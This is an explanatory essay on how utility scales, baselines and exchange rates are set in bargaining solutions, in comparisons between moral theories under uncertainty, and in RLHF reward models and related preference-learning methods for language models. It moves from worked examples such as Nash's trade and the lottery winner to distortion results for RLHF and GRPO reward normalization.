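In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap goods without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so maximizing the sum of their utilities would leave it with Bill. But handing it over cuts Bill's total gain by a seventh, from 14 to 12, and raises Jack's by a quarter, from 4 to 5, so the product of their gains rises from 56 to 60. Those fractions stay the same whatever unit is used for each person's utility.

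The division that maximizes the product of two people's utility gains depends on their attitudes to risk. Suppose Ann and Bob can share £100 if they agree how to divide it, and otherwise get nothing. Ann's utility is her money in pounds, and Bob's is the square root of his. The product is highest when Ann gets about £67 and Bob £33. Perhaps a cautious bargainer like Bob should expect this. But Bob may be cautious because he is poor and the first few pounds matter most to him, in which case it is hard to call the result fair.

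### Equal shares of the best possible gain

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution. For each person, we find the largest gain available in any deal that leaves the other no worse off than with no deal. We then choose the best deal that gives both people the same fraction of their largest gain. These fractions are ratios of utility differences, so the choice of units doesn't affect this solution either.

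With the weeds as the baseline, each person can gain at most 3. A one-third chance of x, and otherwise z, gives each an expected gain of 7/3, or 78% of the maximum. Nash's choice, z, gives Ann 67% and Bob 100%. If the baseline is instead that Ann has the allotment, she can gain at most 1 and Bob at most 3, and a 60% chance of x, and otherwise z, gives each of them 60% of their maximum.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution replaces Nash's independence condition with monotonicity, which requires that if Ann's largest possible gain stays the same and Bob can get at least as much as before for any given gain of hers, he shouldn't end up with less. Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose three deals give Ann and Bob gains of 100 and 0, 0 and 100, and 75 and 75. Both solutions choose the last. Now add a fourth deal that gives Ann 100 and Bob 70. It improves Bob's possibilities, but it also has the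 highest product of gains, so his gain under Nash's solution falls to 70. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both people get about 77.

Without independence, however, an extreme option can change the result, as it can under range normalization. Suppose the options also include a garden plan that Ann values at 4 and Bob values at 0, the same as weeds. Nash's solution is still z, but under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution Bob's expected gain falls from 2.33 to 2 because Ann's largest possible gain has gone up.

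### What happens if nobody agrees?

"No deal" has a clear meaning for two gardeners, who can walk away from each other, but it is much less clear when an AI system has to act for millions of users, most of whom have never met.

One candidate for the baseline is what would happen if nobody built the system. If that is a disaster that kills everyone, the baseline guarantees each user only an outcome no worse than death, which is little protection for someone whom millions of others want to hurt. Users would also have a reason to lie, because they could rule out outcomes they merely dislike by claiming that those are worse than death. If enough of them did so, there might be no outcome left to agree on.

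Another possible baseline is the best result each person could secure alone, whatever the others did. This favours people who can harm others. Suppose Ann and Bob are splitting £100, each values money in proportion to the amount, and Ann could burn £60 of Bob's savings. The baseline is then 0 for Ann and −60 for Bob, and the Nash solution gives Ann £80. If she could burn £100, she would get the full £100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution reduces the effect of the £60 threat but still gives her about £62. We could exclude threats from the baseline, but someone would have to decide what counts as a threat. Starting from an equal division of resources would avoid the problem when there are resources to divide, but many collective decisions are about a single law or policy.

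Letting a randomly chosen participant decide can serve as a baseline for any decision. Everyone has the same chance of being chosen, and each person's expected utility can be calculated on their own scale. In the garden example, the baseline is an even chance of x, Ann's favourite, or z, Bob's. Her expected utility is 2.5 and his is 2. No alternative makes one of them better off without making the other worse off, so both bargaining solutions select the coin toss.

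The results are much worse if some participants want to harm others. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), proposed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the idea that a very advanced AI should do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and had thought longer. In one version, a delegate for each person bargains as if a randomly drawn vote would decide the outcome. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who sincerely want everyone else punished as severely as possible. The other delegates would accept a guaranteed lesser punishment to avoid a small chance of the worst one.

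Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with nothing. Even if the other 99% would all create heaven, a random choice is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to a potential victim, which is worse than nothing. The 1% can therefore demand all the resources in return for not doing harm. This result doesn't require comparing utilities between people, because the factor of 100 is a ratio of differences on each victim's own scale.

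A commenter on Cederborg's post doubts that anybody would still want eternal torture after reflection. Cederborg answers that the rules would give extra influence to whoever most wanted to hurt others, whatever group the AI served. Cederborg also thinks that without the random vote, any solid majority could do anything to everyone else. Cederborg suggests ignoring a preference about another person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of counting it. This rule restricts which preferences enter the bargain, and no choice of zero or unit could replace it.

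### Using only rankings

Voting rules that use only rankings need neither a unit nor a baseline. But they can't distinguish a majority that hardly cares from one that cares a great deal. Suppose two streets, each with nine residents, are choosing between a party with fireworks, a quiet party and no party. Here are their vNM utilities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| | Fireworks | Quiet party | No party |
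|---|---|---|---|
| First street, each of five residents | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| First street, each of four residents | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **First street, total** | **5** | **8.75** | **3.6** |
| Second street, each of five residents | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Second street, each of four residents | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| **Second street, total** | **5** | **4.25** | **0.2** |

On the first street, the majority would be almost as happy with a quiet party, while the other four consider fireworks far worse than either alternative. On the second, the majority cares a lot about having fireworks. The rankings are the same on both streets, so any rule that uses only rankings must treat the streets alike. Majority voting chooses fireworks on both, by 5 to 4 against either alternative. The Borda count chooses the quiet party on both, with 13 points against 10 for fireworks. If the totals in the table are the right standard,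 each rule gets one street wrong.

Computer scientists call the worst loss of this kind a voting rule's distortion. Aziz defines it as the highest ratio, over all cases, of the greatest total utility available to the total the rule achieves. For majority voting on the first street, the ratio is 8.75/5, or 1.75. Multiplying the four residents' utilities by a million would make the ratio enormous, which is one reason researchers normalize utilities before calculating distortion. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) also measures distortion using Nash welfare, the geometric mean of everyone's utilities. Multiplying one voter's utilities can't change which option has the higher Nash welfare, so a rule's distortion by this measure is the same with or without normalization.

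### Does the product avoid comparisons or hide them?

*Quantifying Inefficiency* quotes Arrow's 1951 claim that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". Someone who agrees can still use the Nash product, since its ranking of options stays the same under separate changes to each person's scale, as long as each person's baseline changes with their scale. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) objects to the common description of Nash welfare as a good trade-off between fairness and efficiency, because calling it a trade-off assumes that we can compare people's utilities.

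But the method does trade one person's gain against another's. When it chooses z over the weeds, Ann gains 2 and Bob gains 3. We would get the same choice by adding their gains with weights of 1/2 for Ann and 1/3 for Bob, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The totals are about 1.83 for x, 1.17 for y and 2 for z. These weights make Ann's whole gain from z count exactly as much as Bob's. Caradonna and Raines similarly show that the Nash product is a sum in an implicit common unit. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution likewise treats people's largest possible gains as equal, and majority voting treats every preference between two options as equal.

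Aziz describes a standard that avoids comparing different people's utilities. To test an outcome at level α, a number between 0 and 1, we multiply everyone's utilities under each available alternative by α. The outcome meets the standard if no alternative is then better for someone and worse for nobody. Rescaling one person's utilities doesn't change the result. But x and z both meet the standard at the highest level, 1, so it can't help Ann and Bob choose between them.

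The Nash product can be calculated without comparing people's utilities, but it implies an exchange rate between their gains. Whether that rate needs justification depends on how the product is used. Nash asked what two equally skilled bargainers should expect from a deal that either could refuse, and an answer to that question can be correct without being fair. A planner who applies the same formula to people who can't refuse has to explain why a 1% rise in one person's gain should offset a 1% fall in another's.

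## How can moral theories with separate scales be compared?

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true has a problem much like that of a planner with two people's utilities. The best-known proposal is to maximize expected choice-worthiness, the sum of the choice-worthiness c(A) that each theory T assigns to an option A, weighted by our credence P(T) in that theory:

EC(A) = P(T₁)c₁(A) + … + P(Tₙ)cₙ(A).

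*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) describes a lottery winner who wants to give the money away. On an impartial view, giving it to the charity Malaria Consortium scores 1,000 and giving it to family scores 10. On a view that favours relatives, the scores are 40 and 60. The winner has 40% credence in the first view and 60% in the second, so the charity gets 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the family gets 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. The rule recommends the charity, although the winner thinks the view that favours relatives is more likely.

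Supporters see this as ordinary caution. People wear seat belts even though they don't expect to crash, and someone who thinks eating meat is probably fine might still avoid it because there is a small chance that it is gravely wrong.

The theories don't need a common zero. If we add a million to both scores on the family view, both totals rise by 600,000 and the charity still wins. But if we multiply that view's scores by 100, the totals become 2,800 for the charity and 3,604 for the family, so the family wins. The totals tie at a factor of 33, because before rescaling the charity's lead on the impartial view contributes 0.4 × 990 = 396 and the family's lead on the family view contributes 0.6 × 20 = 12. The rule therefore requires unit comparability between theories, just as utilitarianism requires it between people.

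### The case against any exchange rate

Total and average utilitarianism illustrate how much depends on the exchange rate between theories. Suppose eight billion people each have a well-being of 5, and we could create another billion people at 4. Total well-being would rise by 4 billion, but average well-being would fall by about 0.11. To compare the gain with the loss, we could choose a population size and stipulate that raising everyone's well-being by 1 in a world of that size counts equally under both theories. For someone who divides their credence between the two, whether to create the extra people can depend on the size chosen.

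| Population at which we match the theories | Credence in the total view above which creating the people is better |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 36 billion |
| 8 billion | 18% |
| 1 quadrillion | 99.996% |

Gustafsson cites Broome's point that equating one unit of each, as the first row does, gives the average view almost no weight. Gustafsson adds that any other rate seems arbitrary and even more implausible.

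Many philosophers conclude that there is no correct rate for converting one theory's scale into another's. *Uncertain Values* (Riedener 2021) quotes Edward Gracely, who called comparisons between theories "essentially meaningless", and Broome, who thought that for most theories "we cannot take a sensible average". James Hudson argued that different theories generally lack a common measure, and Gustafsson and Olle Torpman shared these doubts.

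Skeptics' best argument is that the reasons for believing a moral theory don't support any particular unit of value. An argument for utilitarianism might convince someone that saving two lives is twice as good as saving one, but this remains true if we multiply all the theory's values by a thousand. So a person can have credence in two theories without being committed to any exchange rate between them. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* illustrates the difficulty with someone torn between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing the innocent. If that person should kill one to save seven but not to save six, it is hard to see what could make seven the right threshold.

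One reply is that all moral theories use a single universal scale. Gustafsson points out that there would then be many versions of utilitarianism, some assigning everything twice as much value as others do. No known argument for utilitarianism favours one version over another, so how a person divides their credence among them would be as arbitrary as an exchange rate between separate scales.

Gustafsson and Torpman once defended an alternative called My Favourite Theory, which is to follow the theory one has most credence in. The lottery winner would then give the money to family. Critics object that this ignores how much more is at stake on the impartial view, but a sceptic can reply that 990 points on one scale aren't more than 20 points on another if nothing connects the scales.

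### Equal stakes in each decision

Lockhart's rule converts between the two scales by treating their ranges as equal within each decision. The lottery winner's options differ by 20 points on the family view and 990 on the impartial view, so one point on the family view counts as much as 49.5 on the impartial view. Because there are only two options, the view with more credence determines the choice, and the money again goes to family.

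Suppose the winner could also burn the money, which scores 0 on the impartial view and −940 on the family view. Both gaps become 1,000, so a point counts equally on both views. The weighted totals are then about 0.99 for the charity and 0.60 for the family, so the charity wins. An extra option might reasonably change what the winner should do, but it is less plausible that the option to burn the money changes how two moral theories compare.

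Sepielli objected that because the exchange rate between theories varies from one decision to another, Lockhart's rule can lead someone to choose a course of action that is worse than an available alternative according to every theory they have credence in. Sepielli considered equalizing the gap between the best and worst conceivable options instead, but pointed out that many theories, such as total utilitarianism, have no best or worst conceivable option.

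Sepielli also proposed finding options on which two theories agree about the ratios of value differences, and treating each of those differences as the same size in both theories. MacAskill replied that different sets of such options can give conflicting exchange rates between the theories. Total and average utilitarianism agree about all such ratios when the population size is fixed, but each population size gives a different rate, as in the table above. Sepielli later abandoned the proposal.

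### Choosing what is worse on every theory

Gustafsson extends the objection about sequences of choices to every method that avoids real comparisons between theories. Suppose someone has 50% credence in each of two theories and is about to read an argument that will raise their credence in one of them to 60%, but they don't know which one. They will then choose between a compromise, worth 4 on both theories, and a partisan option, worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other.

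1. After reading the argument, the person uses equal range or equal variance, which agree when there are only two options. On a 0-to-1 scale, the partisan option gets 0.6 and the compromise gets 0.4, so the person takes the partisan option whichever theory the argument favours.
2. Now go back to before the reading and suppose that the first theory is true. Given this, the chance that the argument favours it is (0.6 × 0.5)/0.5, or 60%.
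3. On the first theory, the plan of always taking the partisan option therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always compromising has a value of 4.
4. The same calculation applies to the second theory.

The person can therefore know in advance that the plan they will follow is worse in expectation whichever theory is true. No step in this reasoning compares value between theories. If the argument shifts credence by ε instead of 10 percentage points, the partisan plan is worth 3 + 4ε, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below ¼. My Favourite Theory and the Borda count recommend the same plan.

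The available options depend on which theory the argument favours, which may seem odd, so Gustafsson's second version uses a coin toss to determine which theory the partisan option suits. That option is now worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and the compromise is worth 6 on both. The person takes the partisan option only when it suits the theory they now find more credible. On each theory, this plan is worth 5.3, compared with 6 for always compromising.

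Keeping one exchange rate throughout avoids the problem. In the first version, suppose a point on the second theory is worth k points on the first. The partisan option is better only when k is below ½ if the argument favours the first theory, and only when k is above 2 if it favours the second, so no single rate makes the partisan option better in both cases.

Variance normalization can also produce a constant exchange rate if we apply it across all possible decisions. Gustafsson objects that a person's choice would then depend on options they can no longer reach, or on probabilities they assigned before they had any evidence. This objection concerns how the rate is set, and the method is still much better than one whose rate changes with each decision. Gustafsson allows that maximizing expected choice-worthiness might be the best approach even if the rate is partly arbitrary, as long as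 it stays constant.

### Theories that share principles

Tarsney looks for a rate in what theories have in common. Clara is sure that pleasure is good in itself, but unsure whether beauty is too. Let a hedon be a unit of pleasure, and let an aestheton be the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon if beauty has value. If her credence in the pleasure-only theory is p, the expected value of an option is

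EV = hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons.

Suppose Clara must choose whether her town builds a funfair, worth 10 hedons (units of pleasure), or plants a garden, worth 4 hedons and 15 aesthetons (units of beauty). She has credence p that only pleasure has value, and credence 1 − p that beauty has value too, with one aestheton worth as much as one hedon. The funfair's expected value is then 10, and the garden's is 4 + 15(1 − p). Clara should choose the funfair if p is 0.7, because the garden's expected value is 8.5, but she should choose the garden if p is 0.5, because its expected value rises to 11.5.

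The method can also link theories that share no values. A theory on which only pleasure matters and one on which only knowledge matters become comparable if Clara also has some credence in a theory on which both matter. Theories can also share a rule about risk. Tarsney's David thinks that an absolute ban applies whenever it is more than 50% likely that an act would violate it. He could kill Thomas to stop him killing ten people. If David thinks it is 80% likely that Thomas is an innocent threat and 60% likely that killing innocent threats is forbidden, and these probabilities are independent, the chance that killing Thomas would violate a ban is 48%, so he may kill him.

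Sometimes shared principles only narrow the range of possible rates. Simone divides her credence equally between utilitarianism and a theory that gives people below some level of well-being twice the weight of people above it. That theory might give the worse-off more weight than utilitarianism does, or it might give the better-off less. If nothing settles which, Tarsney suggests that its weight for the worse-off is between one and two times the utilitarian weight. Simone should then prefer giving 10 units of well-being to the worse-off over giving 12 to the better-off, because the first option has the higher expected value at every rate in the range. If the better-off would get 14, which option she should prefer depends on the rate.

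All this assumes that a hedon is worth the same whether or not beauty also has value. Tarsney admits that this assumption could fail, for example if Clara thinks that pleasure is the only good if morality is objective, and that beauty matters only if morality depends on human attitudes. Riedener has a more basic worry, that if only pleasure has value, there may be no fact about how valuable pleasure would have been if beauty had value too. In other work, Tarsney compares the assumption to assuming that the value of pleasure doesn't depend on whether pressing a button will save five people or kill ten. Riedener replies that an ordinary moral truth, such as that the value of pleasure depends on its intensity and duration, is enough for the button case but doesn't cover what would follow if a false moral theory were true.

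Riedener does agree with Tarsney's verdict about Clara. Clara isn't uncertain about the value of pleasure, so it is natural to hold that value fixed, and more is then at stake if beauty matters too. Equal range and equal variance can't account for this, because they depend only on the pattern of a theory's values, not on what the theory is about.

Tarsney concedes that groups of comparable theories may turn out to be "few, small, and far between". *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi 2022) describes Extani, who can't decide whether it is acceptable to eat fish because he is torn between the theories of W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. The two theories share no principle that would fix an exchange rate between them. For cases like this, Tarsney suggests that we might compare theories within each group and then take a best guess between groups. His main point against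 the sceptics still holds, since Extani's difficulty gives Clara no reason to ignore her own uncertainty.

### Can we leave theories out?

The philosopher Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 that people should divide their credence between hypotheses about how valuable their options are, without considering theories. This is meant to remove the need for an exchange rate between theories.

Aboodi tests this by imagining that Extani finds a blog post by Singer and an old manuscript by Ross, each of which recommends maximizing the expected value of a particular function. Extani can now ignore the theories behind the two functions and be uncertain between the functions themselves, but he still has no reason to think they use the same unit.

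Carr's method works better for Inti, whose uncertainty comes from her own conflicting intuitions. She first assumes that animal suffering is negligible compared with human concerns, and assigns 1 to eating the fish, −1 to avoiding it and 0 to morally neutral acts. She then keeps the same unit and assumes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Avoiding the fish is still −1, because the frustration of missing it is as bad as before, but eating it is now −6. If she finds the two assumptions equally likely, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding has −1, so she should avoid it.

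Inti can justify her unit, the frustration, because she built both hypotheses with it. It plays the same role for her as the hedon does for Clara. She could have attached a moral theory to each hypothesis and done the same calculation, so whether people think in terms of theories makes no difference. Either way, they need some reason to believe that their hypotheses share a unit, and Extani has no such reason.

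### Deliberation and desire

Riedener holds that a comparison between moral theories concerns how to evaluate options under uncertainty. Suppose someone claims that pleasure would be worth twice as much if beauty also had value. This means that a person with equal credence in a theory that values beauty and one that doesn't should be indifferent between producing one pleasure if beauty has value and two such pleasures if it doesn't. That interpretation gives the claim a clear meaning but doesn't explain what would make it true.

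Riedener's constructivist answer is that the correct comparisons are the ones we would reach through ideal deliberation about what to do when uncertain, guided by norms for forming beliefs. One such norm might be to revise existing beliefs as little as possible. Clara already has a view about how much pleasure matters, and considering that beauty might matter gives her no reason to change it. This approach gives the same exchange rate as Tarsney's method, but it doesn't require a fact about how valuable things would be on a false theory.

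Other cases are harder. Someone who formed all their moral judgements in a world of eight billion people might match total and average utilitarianism at that size, which gives the 18% threshold in the table. But someone who deliberated in 1960, when there were about three billion people, would have got a threshold of about 8%. It seems odd for the weight of a moral theory to depend on the year. And Extani has no settled belief about how Ross's reasons compare with Singer's, so asking him to keep his existing beliefs doesn't help.

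Makins suggests a more radical change, which is to stop taking values from the theories altogether. We should instead ask how much the person would desire each option, supposing that a theory were true, and maximize

ED(A) = P(T₁)d(A | T₁) + … + P(Tₙ)d(A | Tₙ).

Here d is the strength of one person's desires, so there is only one scale. Suppose the lottery winner would want to help the charity by a margin of 10 if the impartial view were true, and to help family by a margin of 8 if the other view were true. The weighted margins are 4 and 4.8, so the family gets the money. The method also covers the Ten Commandments, which forbid acts without assigning them numbers. *Moral Uncertainty* proposes separate voting methods for theories that lack the structure for expected values. Makins doesn't need them, because a person can still judge how much they would want to avoid lying if the commandment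 against it were binding.

The philosopher Richard Bradley doubts that we can compare desires formed under different suppositions. Makins replies that we do this whenever we find a trip to the beach attractive if it is sunny and unattractive if it rains. Such comparisons may be difficult, but that doesn't make them meaningless.

The drawback is that the exchange rate now depends on what the person cares about. Riedener criticizes a similar view, on which comparisons are entirely up to the individual. On that view, someone with slight credence in the theory that they are a superior being, for whom it is best to do as they please, could give that theory enormous weight and be beyond criticism. Makins would answer that we can still criticize such a person morally, because the proposal covers only whether people's choices fit their own beliefs and desires. This position is consistent, but it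 gives no guidance to someone who wants to know how much weight a moral theory deserves.

### When a tiny credence decides everything

Suppose the lottery winner also has one-in-a-million credence in a theory on which passing over one's family is a betrayal, 10 billion points worse than helping them, and that these points are comparable with the others. The charity was ahead by 384 points, but the new theory, weighted by the winner's credence, counts for 10,000 points against it, so the winner must give the money to family. Any credence above about one in 26 million would have the same effect.

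Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, though Makins calls it swamping. It arises because the rule lets large stakes outweigh low credence, which is also why the rule is cautious in the seat belt example. Infinite values cause a separate problem. If an option has infinite value on one theory and infinitely negative value on another, its expected value is undefined.

Finding the true exchange rate doesn't prevent swamping, because if Tarsney's method or Riedener's shows that the betrayal theory really has these stakes, they count in full. A theory that can't be compared with the others can't swamp them, but MacAskill has argued that even a slight credence that incomparable values are at stake can leave every option's expected value undefined, which may be worse. Tarsney replies that an investor who suspects that patriotism and family loyalty are incomparable, and that both bear on which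 shares to buy, would face the same difficulty, so decision theory needs a general solution anyway.

If every theory is rescaled to equal range or equal variance, multiplying all of the betrayal theory's values by a billion no longer increases its influence, and with only two options it can't override theories with more credence. But an unlikely theory can still determine the choice if the main options differ little in value under the other theories compared with how much they differ from some extreme alternative. This happened to Sophie, who had 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. Rescaling also removes real differences in stakes, such as the extra value at stake for Clara if beauty matters.

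Under My Favourite Theory, high stakes never give a theory extra influence. But someone with 51% credence that eating meat is harmless would then be free to eat it for a slightly tastier meal, despite 49% credence that doing so is a terrible wrong. An unlikely theory can also decide everything if a person's credence is split many ways. MacAskill imagines someone who is almost certain of prioritarianism but unsure how much priority the worse-off should get. If each version of prioritarianism has less credence than utilitarianism, the person must follow utilitarianism, even when all those versions recommend something else. Gustafsson replies that we can count the versions as one theory if they belong together.

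Another approach is to put an upper limit on how much value any theory can assign. Makins notes that such limits raise their own disputes. Close to the limit, for instance, saving another billion lives would add almost no value.

On Makins's own proposal, whether swamping occurs depends on the person's desires. If the winner would want to avoid the betrayal by a margin of only 1,000, even supposing the betrayal theory is true, a one-in-a-million credence in that theory contributes 0.001, too little to change the choice. Someone with more extreme desires would still be swamped, but Makins thinks it reasonable for such a person's choices to reflect those desires. Because the proposal lets desires vary in this way, it also lets people escape a demanding theory by caring little about what it demands, even when they think it is probably true.

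## How do AI systems set units when they learn and combine preferences?

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers of language models learn one from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of two answers to the same request they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to thousands of these choices, and it gives each answer a number called its reward. They then train the language model to maximize expected reward, usually with a limit on how much it can differ from the starting model.

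Most reward models use a formula published by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. The chance that someone chooses answer a over answer b depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Under this formula, r(a) − r(b) is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing a over b. If people choose a over b 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, so the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. If they also choose b over c 75% of the time, the gap between a and c is about 2.2, and the formula gives odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of choosing a over c. Real choices don't fit the formula perfectly, so developers look for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

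### What the choices reveal

Adding 10 to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the fitted rewards are unique up to such a shift, provided that each answer beats every other answer at least once. The shift does no harm in training because it adds the same amount to the expected reward of every possible way of answering.

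Doubling every reward does change the predictions, since it turns a 75% preference into a 90% one. So the rewards have a unit, and a gap of 1 always means that people choose the better answer about 73% of the time. But this unit measures the consistency of choices. If u is how much a person values each answer, the general form of the model is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u(b)))),

where a higher β means less random choices. A gap of 2 with a β of ½ produces exactly the same choices as a gap of 1 with a β of 1. The fitted reward is β times u, and choices alone can't separate the two.

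This becomes a comparison between people when developers pool their answers. Suppose Ann prefers a and Bob prefers b, and the choice matters equally to both. Ann concentrates and picks a 90% of the time, while Bob is distracted and picks b 75% of the time. Separate reward models would give Ann a reward gap of 2.2 and Bob a gap of 1.1, so adding them would count Ann twice as much. In the pooled data, a wins 57.5% of the comparisons, so it gets the higher reward. This is much like counting noticeable differences and is open to the same objection, that a person can be very consistent about something that hardly matters to them.

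Pooling also limits how much a strong preference can count. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% of people mildly prefer a new answer to a standard one and the rest strongly dislike it. Say the utility gaps, new minus standard, are 1 and −10. The average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, which favors the standard answer. But the first group picks the new answer 73% of the time and the second group almost never does, so the new answer wins about 51% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. The new answer would still win about 51% if the second group's gap were −1,000.

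Aouad and colleagues show that when there are many answers, standard fitting produces a weighted average of people's preferences, at least when the differences between answers follow a normal distribution. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is their chance of choosing the first answer. This quantity is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 90% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. The formula implies that for someone with very strong preferences, doubling the strength roughly halves the weight, so that person's influence levels off but doesn't vanish. This is milder than Aouad and colleagues' conclusion that the most decisive people are ignored in the limit.

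### How far short of the best average?

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the ratio researchers use for voting rules, but with average utilities instead of totals. They assume each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and everyone has the same β, then look for the population for which the distortion is worst.

In a population close to their worst case, with β at 5, about 20% of people value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0. Everyone else values a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses a, and the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time, so a wins half of its comparisons. The other answers also split evenly among themselves. If each person makes only one comparison, the data look like coin tosses, and no method can identify a. But a has an average utility of about 0.2, against 0.08 for each of the others, so a method that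 picks one of the others has a distortion of about 2.5.

Distortion is a ratio of utilities, so it depends on where zero is set. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities would cut the distortion to 1.11 without changing any choices. The conclusion that *a* is the better answer also depends on the shared β, which makes the majority's gap of 0.1 count as a tenth of the minority's gap. If we rescaled everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, the other answers would average 0.8 and *a* only 0.2, so picking *a* would be the mistake.

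Given these assumptions, Gölz and colleagues prove how bad each method can get, even with unlimited data:

| Method | Worst distortion, β = 5 | Worst distortion, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person, many answers | At least 2.5 | At least 5 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 2.5 | 5 |
| RLHF with no limit on drift | Between 2.5 and 6.4 | Between 5 and 25 |

Without a limit on drift, RLHF picks the winner of the Borda count, the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons. Nash learning, which doesn't fit rewards, looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other permitted mix. Those mixes include the one with the highest average utility, so the average utility of the mix it finds can't fall too far below that.

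When the language model must stay close to its starting point, Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, but the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with β. Suppose β is 10 and there are three answers, a, b and c. Nearly everyone values them at 0.1, 0 and 1, but two people in 10,000 value them at 0, 1 and 0. Answer c beats both of the others almost every time, but b beats c slightly more often than a does because of the few people who prefer b. If almost all the comparisons involve c, b ends up with a higher reward than a. This wouldn't matter if the language model could learn to give c, but if it started out almost never giving c and can't move far, it learns to give b rather than a. The average utility of b is 0.0002, a five-hundredth of a's. This result requires c to appear more than 20,000 times as often as a or b, so the example shows what RLHF permits rather than what it usually does.

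The same formula ranks language models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors choose between two models' answers. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top model could in principle have a much lower average utility than a lower-ranked model.

### Siding with the majority

The coin-toss example shows that no method can find the best average in every population. Aouad and colleagues therefore consider only populations in which people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for everyone who likes an answer more than average, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. They also assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy and that one reference option has a utility of 0 for everyone.

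Under symmetry, the answer with the higher average utility also wins more than half of the comparisons. The sign estimator therefore ignores the size of a majority and fits rewards that order as many choices as possible correctly. Developers only need to change the function that scores errors in the fitting procedure. The method finds how answers rank by average utility, but not how far apart they are.

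To test the sign estimator, Aouad and colleagues used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They asked the language model GPT-4o-mini how probable it was that each simulated person would prefer one answer to another, for 43,834 pairs of answers. From these probabilities they fitted a list of 2,880 numbers describing each person's preferences, and used the average list as the target. With 200,000 comparisons, standard RLHF fitting produced an estimate that pointed about 63 degrees away from the target, while the sign estimator's pointed about 41 degrees away. The sign estimator ranked 8% of pairs differently from the target, compared with 12% for standard fitting. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method is somewhat robust to violations of it. The sign estimator also did better than sorting people into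 two, three or five groups and fitting a reward model to each.

The target average, however, comes from the probabilities of people's choices, so a simulated person who chooses more decisively counts as having more at stake. The experiment therefore tests how well a method recovers this average, not whether it is the right one. Without symmetry, the sign estimator can also fail badly. In the population with gaps of 1 and −10, the new answer still wins 51% of comparisons, so the estimator gives the same wrong result as RLHF.

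### Judging strength by speed

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to recover information that choices leave out. They borrow a model from psychology in which evidence for the two options builds up as a random walk. The walk drifts towards the better option at a speed v, the difference in utility, and the person chooses when it reaches a boundary at b or −b. The chance of choosing the better option is

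1 / (1 + e^(−2bv)),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with 2b in place of β. The average decision time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), so it falls as v rises.

In the population with gaps of 1 and −10, the people who dislike the new answer would decide in about 22% of the time the others take. Recording decision times would therefore reveal the minority's strong preference, which the choices alone don't show. Echenique and colleagues estimate v from each decision, giving more weight to very fast choices, and average the estimates. They prove that with enough data this average approaches the true one, even if each person is anonymous and decides only once. The distortion then falls to 1, the best possible value.

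Their test on real decisions used 98 people who made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. With 5,000 of these choices, their method came within about 4 degrees of the average preference, while the standard method levelled off between 6 and 7 degrees. The gain is modest, and the task had only two features. The time someone takes to compare two long answers also includes reading time, and the usual datasets for training language models don't record response times.

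The proof assumes that everyone's walk has the same boundary and the same randomness. If boundaries differ, someone who clicks quickly to finish the task can be mistaken for someone with strong preferences. Doubling a person's drift, boundary and randomness together changes neither their choices nor their response times. So although response times add evidence about strength of preference, the exchange rate between Ann's utility and Bob's still depends on the assumption that their walks are equally random.

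### Rescaling rewards during training

Developers also have to set units when they combine several goals, such as correctness and brevity. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, has the model write several answers to each question and gives each answer a reward. It then applies variance normalization to the rewards for each question separately. Each answer's normalized reward, called its advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

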